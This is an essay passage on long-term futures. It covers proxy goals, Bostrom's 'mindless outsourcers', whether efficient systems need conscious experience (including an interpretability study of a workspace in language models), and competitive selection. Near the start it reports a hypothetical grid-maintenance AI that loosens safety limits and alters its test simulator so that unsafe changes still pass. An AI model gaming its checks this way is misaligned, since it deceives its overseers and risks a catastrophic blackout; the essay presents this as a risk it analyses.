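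Their theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who learns that people hate one famine can infer that they would hate the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to a world in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that this wouldn't help much, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. Since learning from examples depends on generalisation, the theorem is weak evidence about how much information a learned goal would need.

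Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. They give the producer a score of λ times its proxy objective, minus a penalty for departing from harmless default behaviour. A higher λ means more optimisation pressure. If some default behaviours are better than others, then some goal and some λ above zero give a better expected result than the default, however little information people can provide. The theorem doesn't show how to find that goal and λ, and the improvement might be tiny. But it is consistent with the website example, where optimising a flawed goal improved the website until it reached (5, 5, 5, 5).

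Marklund and colleagues think the catastrophe would come from the machine's competence. They imagine a machine that maintains an electricity grid's software, with the goal of reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A clumsy machine would struggle to write a change that anyone accepted, but a highly capable one could loosen the limits and alter the simulator so that the software still passed the tests, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The engineers could correct the goal once they noticed this trick, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

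### Would other people's values fail the same test?

Carlsmith traces much of the problem to the assumption that some agent will gain control of everything and then optimise extremely hard. He has pointed out elsewhere that the problem can arise without extreme optimisation. Even a half-hearted paperclip maker produces little of what people value. But a paperclip maker's goal differs more than slightly from human values. An assistant whose goal is to be helpful and one whose idea of helpfulness is slightly distorted would do much the same things in ordinary circumstances, and it would take strong optimisation to make their behaviour diverge.

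If strong optimisation makes similar values diverge, the argument seems to apply to differences between people too. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict moral rules agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might recommend that everyone sing hymns for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience endlessly, or with blissful lives in a simulation, two of the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Even two hedonists might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each might then see the other's ideal universe as wasted.

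Carlsmith takes this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. A person's values can change a little after a book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion, so if every small difference were fatal, each person could trust only their present self to run the universe. He doesn't accept this, and thinks a great many people with complete control would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. One possible explanation is that people would come to agree if they thought long enough, but he calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

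In her 2022 essay, Grace argues from the same disagreements that human values span a range, and that people will probably still differ after any amount of reflection. If a machine's values fell within that range, its ideal future should on average be no worse for a given person than another human's ideal future. Someone who fears such a machine should therefore be equally afraid of being ruled by most of their neighbours.

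However, a goal can be close to human values and still fall outside the region they occupy. Human values vary much more in some respects than in others. People disagree about how much equality matters, but almost nobody is indifferent to whether anyone has experiences. A machine could agree with the average person about equality, freedom and art more closely than most people do, and still not care whether anyone has experiences. On the multiplying view, that one unusual difference could reduce value more than all the usual differences between people combined.

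History gives little guidance here, because nobody has ever been able to optimise the whole world for one set of values. Carlsmith notes that people live together partly by preventing anyone from gaining unlimited power, so they never find out what any one of them would do with it. Checks and balances let people live together with less agreement on values than they would otherwise need.

### How many things have to go right?

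In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a future people would choose, with abundance, freedom and little suffering, could miss most of the value that was achievable. They suggest that a future's value may behave like the product of many factors, such as which beings exist, how well their lives go, how society treats digital minds and what it does with the resources of space. A serious mistake about any one of these could then lose most of the value, even if everything else went well.

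If value is the product of ten factors and each is at 90% of its best, the total is 35% of the maximum. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its best, the chance that the product exceeds half the maximum is less than one in a thousand. With two factors, the chance is about 15%.

How far this applies depends on which components of value multiply. The number of lives and their average quality do, at least for people who think that total wellbeing matters. The values of two cities, one full of music and the other full of sport, seem to add instead, since a third city with neither would not make the first two worse. Some people also think that value has an upper limit. Some versions of this view make an almost ideal future easy to reach, because a moderate amount of good things already comes close to the limit.

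A small share of the best achievable value can still be a large amount. A civilisation spread across a galaxy might achieve one percent of what it could and still contain far more love, art and discovery than the Earth has ever had. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument, this would be a nearly total loss, but it would be odd to say that such a civilisation had produced little of what humans value. A galaxy of wheat is different because it contains no experience. Many people think that friendship, art and discovery are worth little unless someone experiences them. On their view, experience is a factor that multiplies the others, so if it is zero, the total is zero for any amount of wheat.

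## Does efficient production need minds that have experiences?

If a galaxy of wheat is worth nothing because nobody in it has any experiences, it matters a great deal whether an efficient economy would contain experiences. Today's economy does, because employers need people and people are conscious. But employers don't pay for the consciousness itself. A firm pays a clerk to add up figures, and the clerk has experiences while doing it. Like anything valuable that comes with an input, those experiences are safe only until a cheaper technique does the work without them.

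### The mindless outsourcers

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom described how experience might disappear from an economy in a scenario named "The Mindless Outsourcers". It begins with uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of all its neurons on a computer. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs, called modules, and to connect them with parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more of the others, so they earn more, and the standard spreads.

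An upload that needs to do its accounts can now rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic itself. It then hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally hands over its decisions to an executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

Suppose that running an upload costs $100 a day, of which arithmetic takes $10, language $30 and decisions $60. A specialist can do the arithmetic for $2, and communication adds $3, so the upload outsources it and the total falls to $95. Another specialist can handle language for $12, but translating between that module and the rest of the mind would cost $25, so the upload keeps doing language itself. If a common standard later cuts the translation cost to $5, the upload outsources language too, and the total falls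 to $82. Outsourcing decisions for $35, plus $10 for communication, lowers the total to $67 and leaves little of the upload except a list of goals and some property.

Nobody in this story decides to end a mind, and each purchase looks sensible. The result could still be a society with structures more intelligent and intricate than anything that exists now, but with no one whose welfare matters. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called such a society "a Disneyland with no children". He thinks it would be worthless because its machines would not be conscious, not because they had replaced humans. In his view, a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious human.

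The scenario occurs only if human-like minds are no longer the cheapest way to do the work once people can copy modules and join them together, and if the cheaper design has no experiences. It also requires an economy in which nobody who values experience can afford to preserve it. Bostrom accepts that machines without feelings could be good for conscious beings if they increased the resources those beings owned.

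### Are human-like minds the cheapest design?

Human brains evolved under constraints that computers don't share. People can't copy skills from one brain to another, and they can exchange thoughts only through narrow channels such as speech and writing. Each person therefore needs a full set of abilities. Bostrom argues that human-like minds may be the best design only under these constraints, and that they might have no place once the constraints are gone.

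He also gives a reason to doubt this. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might have to fit the executive module. The most efficient bundles of abilities would then be roughly the size of a human mind. The economist Ronald Coase argued similarly in 1937 that a firm keeps a job in-house when finding, instructing and checking an outsider would cost more than the outsider saves. In the example above, an upload whose translation costs stayed at 25 would keep using its own language.

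Companies have had cheap communication for decades and still do much of their work in-house. They often outsource cleaning and payroll, but most keep their own managers. This suggests that some functions are worth keeping together. The comparison is weak evidence about minds, because a company can't take a manager's judgement out of his head and connect it to someone else's memory.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raised a different objection, that an emulated brain would keep all its evolved traits unless something altered it. That is a good reason to expect early uploads to be much like people. But buying in a module is an alteration, and the scenario consists of many such purchases. An economy could also do without uploads, since the artificial systems companies sell today didn't begin as copies of anyone's brain.

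The first premise is therefore plausible for mature technology, though it is uncertain how far minds would split into separate modules. But the first premise doesn't establish the second. A colony of a million connected modules might have experiences even though it would be nothing like a person. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, though we usually assume that companies and countries have no experiences beyond those of the people in them.

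### What a shared workspace is good for

Whether the cheaper design would have experiences depends on what produces them, and theories of consciousness disagree about that. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain has many specialised processors for tasks such as recognising faces or keeping the body upright, and they work unconsciously and in parallel. A shared workspace takes in a little information at a time and makes it available to all the processors. A person can then talk about it, remember it and use it in a plan.

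The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neuronal version of the theory, hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter this workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking. Brains and machines might both arrive at one when they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on what they are doing.

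A workspace might be efficient because it can reduce the number of links between modules. Connecting each of 100 modules directly to every other would take 9,900 one-way links, but giving each module one link for writing to a shared workspace and one for reading from it would take only 200. The saving is largest when nobody knows in advance which modules will have to work together. A production line that always passes its work through the same 100 modules in the same order needs only 99 links, so adding a workspace would be wasteful.

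Experiments on people fit this division of labour. In one, volunteers heard a tone and then felt a puff of air in the eye. When the tone was still sounding as the puff arrived, they learned to blink at the tone even if they never noticed the connection. When the tone ended about a second before the puff, only those who noticed the connection learned to blink. Dehaene and Naccache take this as evidence that holding information across a delay requires conscious access.

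If global workspace theory is right, the outsourcers' economy might contain conscious experience. As long as production included new problems, modules that shared a workspace could be more efficient than modules that didn't, and on this theory they would be conscious. The experience would belong to something very unlike a human being, and it would last only while the workspace's benefits to production outweighed the resources it used.

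### A workspace in language models

Evidence that a workspace can appear simply because it is useful comes from a study by researchers at Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it through a series of layers before predicting the next word. Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that the model was in a position to put into words. They measured how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same point in the text or later, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

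*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, and E is the average. Multiplying an activation by *J*(ℓ), then applying the model's usual step for turning numbers into words, produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point. Averaging over many texts separates what the model could talk about from what it is about to say. Each word has its own pattern of activity, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that combine a small number of these patterns.

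They then tested whether the J-space did more than support speech. They gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5, across 50 questions with a hidden middle step.

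In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. This changed some of its answers but not others.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
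| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model had to detect that the passage was in Spanish for every task, but it used the J-space only when it had to name the language or reason about it. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with the number of characters in a line of text. The count was absent from the J-space when the model was only placing line breaks, but appeared there when they asked the model for it.

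The J-space is also small, as a workspace should be. About 25 word patterns were active at a time, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Many of these patterns overlap in meaning, so they represent fewer separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache report a later estimate of about six.

When the researchers suppressed the ten most active word patterns at each point in a text, the model still judged sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of a smaller, unaltered model.

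The J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it. This supports the idea that capable systems acquire a workspace because it helps them, so producers who cared only about output might keep building systems that have one. But the results also show that much work can go on without it. A machine that only sorted messages or looked up facts could probably manage without a workspace, and in a large enough economy it would be profitable to build such machines separately.

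Another result resembles Bostrom's outsourcing. Suppressing the J-space did much less harm to the model's arithmetic when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps held what the J-space would otherwise have held. A more efficient system might move more and more of its thinking into outside records, and global workspace theory doesn't make clear whether a workspace spread across such records would still be conscious.

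This evidence warrants caution because the method detects only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and many of the swaps failed. Most of the evidence also comes from a company studying its own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### Why a workspace does not show experience

Gurnee and colleagues measured which information a model could report and reason with. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block called this kind of availability access consciousness and distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be in a mental state. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models feel anything. Anthropic likewise states in its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that the findings don't settle this question.

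Dehaene and Naccache think that the question of feeling will disappear once scientists understand access well enough. But they point out that the model has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and none of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a brain's workspace going. They find it hard to imagine what it would be like to process information consciously for one short conversation and then switch off.

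In the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible moral status of artificial systems, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that research on the models' internal mechanisms has produced. They only modestly raise their estimate of the chance that such models feel something. Scientists developed global workspace theory to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others. Every state the scientists compared occurred in a living human brain, so the theory may leave out conditions that all those states shared. For example, consciousness might require living cells or senses that monitor the body.

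They also doubt that the model has a workspace in the full sense. The patterns might become available through many unrelated mechanisms instead of one shared system. No one has shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules that a workspace could connect.

Models' reports of experience don't settle the question either. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space and asked models to describe their stream of consciousness, the answers stayed fluent but became flat and mechanical. But the same thing happened when the models described the feelings of an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to help models write about experience in general.

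Even if activity in the J-space did feel like something, it might not feel good or bad. Butlin and his co-authors compare the J-space's contents to thoughts in words, and note that having the thought "this feels bad" does not itself feel bad. Pleasure and pain may depend on the body, or on a kind of representation that words can't provide. If so, an efficient economy could still involve thinking but no enjoyment.

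### The same work with less experience

On integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, two systems that behave in exactly the same way can differ completely in what they experience. Consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi), which in simplified form is

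Φ = the smallest difference that any cut makes,

where a cut divides the system in two and blocks the influence of one part on the other. Suppose that two switches each copy the other's last position. Blocking the influence in either direction changes what the pair does, so Φ is above zero. Now suppose that the first switch controls the second but nothing runs back. Blocking the influence of the second on the first changes nothing, so Φ is zero.

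It follows that a network in which signals travel only forwards has no consciousness, however capable it is. Tononi and his colleagues have shown that such a network can do the same job as one with loops for a limited time. In 2024, Graham Findlay and colleagues made a similar argument about ordinary computers by analysing a simple computer that simulated a small network with a high Φ. The computer reproduced everything the network did, but its circuits formed many small units with very little Φ each, whatever program it ran.

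If the theory is right, an economy run on conventional digital hardware would contain almost no experience. Even a perfect upload would have almost none, so experience would disappear at the first step of Bostrom's scenario, before any outsourcing. But the result depends on the type of hardware, and some engineers are building chips whose physical layout imitates the brain, partly to save energy. If these became the cheapest way to compute, experience might return even if nobody was trying to create it.

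The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call thinking. He took this as a refutation of integrated information theory, but Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2025 a large group that included supporters of integrated information theory and of global workspace theory published an experiment on 256 people designed to test the two theories against each other. The results conflicted with important predictions of each.

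### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that a faithful copy of a brain would be conscious whatever it was made of. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that responded to every signal exactly as the neurons did, her behaviour would never change. If she ended up with no experience, it must either have vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or have faded gradually. It would be strange for one neuron out of billions to make all the difference. If her experience faded, then halfway through she would look at a tomato, see a dull pink, and sincerely say that it was bright red. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone thinking clearly could be so wrong about her own experience.

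David Chalmers concludes that any two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences. Otherwise, he argues, a person whose neurons were gradually replaced with silicon chips could be wrong about what she was experiencing, which he finds implausible. Supporters of integrated information theory disagree with his conclusion, and accept that she could be wrong in this way. If Chalmers is right, uploads are conscious as long as the model of the brain is detailed enough.

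However, his argument applies only to copies. An arithmetic module that uses a faster method than the brain does is organised differently from the neurons it replaces, so an upload that buys one is no longer a copy, and each further purchase makes it less like one. The argument also relies on the woman's judgements about her own experience, which stay intact because the surgeons preserve everything that produces them. An upload that outsources its functions might give up the parts it would need to notice that something was missing.

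### Work that becomes routine

The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued, most fully in *Artificial You* (2019), that a highly intelligent system might not need consciousness. People need conscious attention when a task is new. A learner driver thinks about every gear change, but after a few years she can drive home while planning dinner. Conscious thought is slow and handles little at a time, so the brain shifts tasks it has mastered to faster, automatic processes. A superintelligent machine would already be an expert in almost everything, and Schneider suggests that it might do all its work without consciousness.

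But experts may be more conscious of their work than this suggests. The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that the best performers often think hard about what they are doing because they keep trying to improve. The driver who remembers nothing of the road may also have experienced it and then forgotten it.

Another objection is that production never becomes entirely routine, because machines break, the weather changes and research raises new problems. Gurnee and colleagues' results support both Schneider and her critics, since the models tested did practised tasks without the J-space but needed it to combine facts in ways the task didn't spell out.

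Schneider's argument is strongest for an economy that maximises a single good with mature technology and no slack, because such an economy would mostly repeat the best method it had found. Perhaps a few conscious systems would deal with surprises while an enormous number of unconscious ones did everything else.

### What evolution suggests

Consciousness exists because animals evolved. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. It would be surprising if consciousness, which is so widespread in human mental life, did nothing to help people survive. In 1890 the psychologist William James pointed out that harmful things such as burns generally hurt, and beneficial things such as food generally feel good. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, natural selection would not have favoured this pattern.

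Experience might still be a by-product. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson compared it to the weight of a polar bear's coat. A heavy coat slows the bear, but a warm coat has to be thick, and therefore heavy. Natural selection favoured the warmth, and the weight came with it. Experience could similarly come with a certain way of processing information. It would then persist for as long as animals or machines processed information that way, even if it served no function.

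Whichever account is right, engineers may not need what evolution needed. Birds flap their wings because muscles work by pulling, whereas engineers had engines and could build aeroplanes that don't flap. But engineers and evolution have sometimes reached the same solution, as with the lenses in cameras and eyes, because the same laws of optics apply to both. Experience might be a result of the materials evolution had available, as flapping is, or something the task itself requires, as a lens is. Something like a workspace has appeared in language models, which have no neurons and didn't evolve. This makes it more likely that the task requires a workspace, but whether experience comes with one remains unknown.

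### Would people let experience disappear?

Some people think fears of a Disneyland with no children are exaggerated. The loss of experience might come in a single step, such as the move from brains to computers or from one type of chip to another. If people cared about experience and could detect it, they would see what was at stake and could refuse to take the step. If the loss came instead from a small alteration to an upload, the change would probably save only a little money, so altered copies would spread slowly and everyone else would have time to react. Preserving experience would also cost little, which would make an agreement to preserve it easier to keep.

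Some of the sceptics add that if people stopped caring about experience as soon as it became inconvenient, they couldn't have valued it much. They compare this concern to the fear that cameras steal the soul, which people forget once they want photographs. This argument is less convincing, because people often neglect things they value deeply when each act of neglect does little harm or harms someone else.

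The outsourcers lose experience in many small steps, which are harder to resist than a single large one. Someone might gladly give up a millionth of what they care about to double the rest, and each such trade would seem worthwhile. But after enough of these trades, nothing they care about would be left.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, compares people who reject such futures to parents who disown their children. He notes that farmers disgusted foragers and industrial life disgusted farmers. He advises people to study in detail what their descendants would enjoy and take pride in before deciding that those descendants have betrayed everything of value. This is good advice about uploads who live strangely, but it doesn't help with the outsourcers, because if Bostrom's second premise is right, they don't enjoy or take pride in anything.

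One commenter on the same post expects any society able to build emulated minds to be the richest in history, and therefore to take ethics more seriously than we do. Another replies that people who share a principle must still coordinate to act on it, which is much harder.

They would also have to know which systems have experiences, and no current test can establish that. Companies can train a machine to talk movingly about its feelings whether or not it has any, and customers may prefer a machine that talks this way. A society could therefore fill up with charming, unconscious machines and believe it had preserved what mattered, or it could treat conscious machines as tools because they spoke in a flat voice. When Gurnee and colleagues made their models' descriptions of inner life flat and mechanical, they could measure the change in the language, but they could not find out whether anything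 had changed for the models.

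## Does competition leave room for anything but more production?

A group might want to preserve experience, and know exactly how to do it, and still lose out to rivals who spend nothing on it. Suppose that two groups own equal amounts of wealth. One reinvests everything it earns. The other spends part of its income on music, holidays and nature reserves, so its wealth grows one percentage point a year more slowly. After *t* years, the second group's wealth as a fraction of the first's is

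e^(−0.01*t*).

This is 37% after a century and about one part in 22,000 (e⁻¹⁰) after 1,000 years. A head start only postpones the result. If the spenders began with 99% of all wealth, their rivals would overtake them after about 460 years and own more than 99% after 1,000.

This selection argument doesn't require most people to have narrow goals. Even if nearly everyone had ordinary human values, a few people who cared only about growth would end up directing nearly all production. But the argument is only about shares, and the spenders could grow richer while their share shrank. If their wealth grew by 2% a year and their rivals' by 3%, the spenders would become hundreds of millions of times richer over 1,000 years. They would be in trouble only if they needed something in fixed supply, such as land, and their rivals outbid them for it or took it by force. In the very long run, though, everything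 is in fixed supply, because no economy can grow by 2% a year forever.

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander describes how the same pressure can make everyone worse off, including those who give in to it first. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. If they all run filters at $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off his filter earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699. He can undercut them until they switch off theirs too, and profits return to zero. Alexander lists four things that have kept such races from destroying everything people value: spare resources, the physical limits of human bodies, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects advanced technology to weaken the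 first three.

### All work and no fun

Bostrom followed his story of the mindless outsourcers with a second scenario, in which workers stay conscious but lose what makes their lives worth living. People evolved to enjoy jokes, games and friendship because these once helped them to survive and have children. In a future economy, the fittest worker might be one who does nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

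Incomes have risen for two centuries, which makes this seem far-fetched. Bostrom attributes that rise to a temporary mismatch between human nature and its surroundings. Income per head can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. People today have far fewer children than they could support, and each child takes many years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double within days. Moving into space wouldn't help for long, since even settlers who spread at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly than an unchecked population of copies could grow.

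Suppose again that an upload costs $100 a day to run and can earn $1,000. Any upload that wants more copies of itself can afford them, and the copies compete for work until the wage falls to about $100. An upload that wants to take every tenth day off would have to earn $111 on each of the other nine. Employers can hire a copy that never takes a day off for $100, so the one that wants leisure can't pay for its own computer.

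Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and care about things other than work, and contrasts them with agents that only maximise fitness. The eudaemonic agents could lose the competition by running out of resources and dying out, or by surviving in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

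Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would preserve a eudaemonic way of life, even if the people who value it were willing to pay for it, as they pay for holidays now. More productive rivals might rob the eudaemonic agents, either openly or by influencing the law. The values of these agents or their descendants might also change, and even a slow drift away from eudaemonic values would matter if no one drifted back. Finally, the survival of this way of life is a public good, which people can enjoy without helping to pay for it. Suppose that a million people would each give up $100 to preserve it and that it costs $10 million. Everyone would gain if each person paid $10, but no single payment makes a noticeable difference, so each person has a reason to keep the money.

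Bostrom rejects the idea of preventing fitness-maximisers from arising, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure, and because preventing every later change of character would require a frozen society. He prefers to change what it takes to succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds with a capacity for enjoyment, so that the economy still used outsourcing where it helped most. But a country that did this alone would produce less than its rivals, and competition between countries would then select against it. Countries with such policies might even abandon them early, once they saw that they were going to fall behind.

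Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforced. With no outside competitors, it could give up some production. Bostrom admits that a singleton might also be oppressive and permanent.

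He also finds a gap in the selection argument. Biologists expect the less efficient of two species in the same niche to die out, but intelligent agents can form alliances. If agents could prove that they were permanently committed to a coalition, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side of a war and be safe afterwards, despite being less efficient.

### The race for empty space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) works out how colonists would compete as they spread from star to star, beyond the reach of any authority. The colonists have varied values and make their own decisions. They send out "seeds", which settle "oases" such as stars, build up industry there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed oases when seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so each oasis goes to whoever lands first.

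In simplified form, the number of daughter colonies that each colony founds is

*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources it has for launching seeds, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. Suppose that colonies at the front launch 1,000 seeds each and half of them arrive, so *G* is 500. One colony could launch earlier or at higher speed, lose 999 of its 1,000 seeds and still leave a descendant, who would be further ahead than all the others. As long as *G* is above one, somebody can trade numbers for speed. Competition therefore pushes the front to the point where *G* is exactly one and, on average, a single seed from each colony survives. A colony that launched a million seeds would lose 999,999 of them. Colonists with other priorities would fall behind and find the oases ahead already taken.

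Ten years later, Hanson (2008) described life on such a frontier in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. His colonists spend little on luxuries and use up each oasis without caring what becomes of it after the seeds have left. He thinks they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their hard lives, as people living at subsistence have done through most of history. He gives his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying to at least 5% of our descendants.

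Hanson adds a deadline to Bostrom's remedy. Any agreement about what settlers may do would have to be in force before growth slows in the region around Earth. While that region is still growing or innovating quickly, its inhabitants can send later, richer expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth there slows, their threats and rewards can no longer influence settlers who are moving away fast enough.

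### Spending later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, argued that people with other values could keep up in this race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. The Eudaimonians can behave almost exactly like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then devote resources to welfare.

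Until then, their only handicap is that their probes must carry instructions about what to do later. Every probe already needs software, star maps and a library of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to this data, and the data would be a small part of the probe's mass. In his example, the instructions slow the probes by one part in a trillion, so the Eudaimonians fall 0.01 light years behind while the Locusts travel 10 billion. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in collisions along the way would matter far more. Each civilisation would end up with roughly half of the reachable universe.

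The arithmetic at the start of this section assumed that one group would fall behind by the same percentage every year. Shulman's Eudaimonians hardly fall behind during the race for stars, and once every star is claimed, they no longer lose territory by growing more slowly. If he is right, selection removes people who spend early, whatever their values, and leaves patient people, some of whom may ultimately want music and nature reserves.

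Shulman's argument depends on at least four assumptions, and Hanson questioned the one about patience. Hanson agreed that a group controlling a large part of the early frontier could control a large part of the resources left at the end, but it would have to compete as hard as everyone else at first and use an oasis only after the front had moved too far ahead for that oasis to matter. He thought this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. This is a fair reply about probes, but humans or their institutions would still have to decide to build such probes and leave resources unspent in the meantime.

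The probes must also copy their instructions faithfully for billions of years. Computers can do this much better than living things. Suppose that each bit of the instructions has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any one copy. If a probe keeps three independent copies and uses the value that most of them share, the chance of an error in that bit falls to about three in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further. Bostrom agrees that error correction could make copying almost perfect, but he is less confident about minds that learn and grow after copying. Probes clever enough to build an industry around another star might interpret the same instructions differently. This risk is smaller for the Locusts, because an instruction to keep expanding is harder to misread than an instruction to make people happy.

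A third assumption is that settlers can defend what they hold. If attackers could easily capture a developed star system, its owners could never stop putting resources into weapons. Hanson assumes that defending a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading it, though he thinks attackers might have enough resources for long-range weapons that destroy an oasis. Shulman also relies on the enormous distances between stars. He adds that settlers who feared an attack could quickly use their resources for whatever they valued, though somewhat less efficiently.

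The argument also requires the race to have a limit. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies recede too fast for anyone to catch, and only those within some billions of light years are reachable. This leaves selection little room to act on small differences in speed. If unclaimed stars went on forever, any handicap would eventually be fatal. After a trillion trillion light years, a delay of one part in a trillion would leave a civilization a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded it long before then.

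Even then, the race would waste a lot of resources. Eudaimonians would also dismantle solar systems to speed up their probes, as long as this increased the total resources they could eventually put to good use. They would stop when few targets remained, while the Locusts would continue for even the slightest gain.

Of the four assumptions, faithful copying and a finite universe look fairly safe, while patience and defence depend on choices and technologies that nobody can predict. Still, Shulman's reply seriously weakens the claim that competition must eliminate everything except growth. But it works only for people who have something to invest. The uploads in Bostrom's scenario earn just enough to pay for their computers, so they can't save anything to enjoy later.

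### Firms that buy only from each other

A competitive economy might still produce a lot of what people value if its owners are people who can afford to spend on it. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), another essay by Alexander, describes how people might lose that ownership. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with machines because each change raises its profits. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If every firm did the same, the economy could build mines, railways and factories indefinitely without producing anything a person wanted.

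The simplest version has two firms, one that uses mining robots to make steel and one that uses steel to make mining robots. Each will sell for money, but will also accept the other's product at a good enough price. Suppose a robot produces 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and building one takes 10 tonnes. A thousand robots then produce enough steel for 1,200 new ones, and after fifty rounds there are about nine million. Both firms would grow by 20% a round without supplying anything to consumers.

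Alexander gives a good reason to doubt that an economy would turn into such a loop. The first firms have to sell to people, because there are no other buyers. Later firms can sell to the first ones, but they still depend on demand that begins with people. Firms can also own other firms, but the chain of ownership should eventually end with a human investor. That investor would get nothing from a steel firm that accepted payment only in robots, and would have good reason to change its management. The loop would also need ore, land and energy. If people owned these, the two firms would have to earn the money to buy them by selling something that outsiders wanted.

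A loop could still form by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that drove the price of a book about flies above $20 million in 2011. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's, so the price rose by about 27% each round until somebody noticed. He also worries about long chains of firms in which each serves the next slightly badly. If each firm preserved 99% of what the buyer wanted, a chain of a hundred firms would preserve only about 37%.

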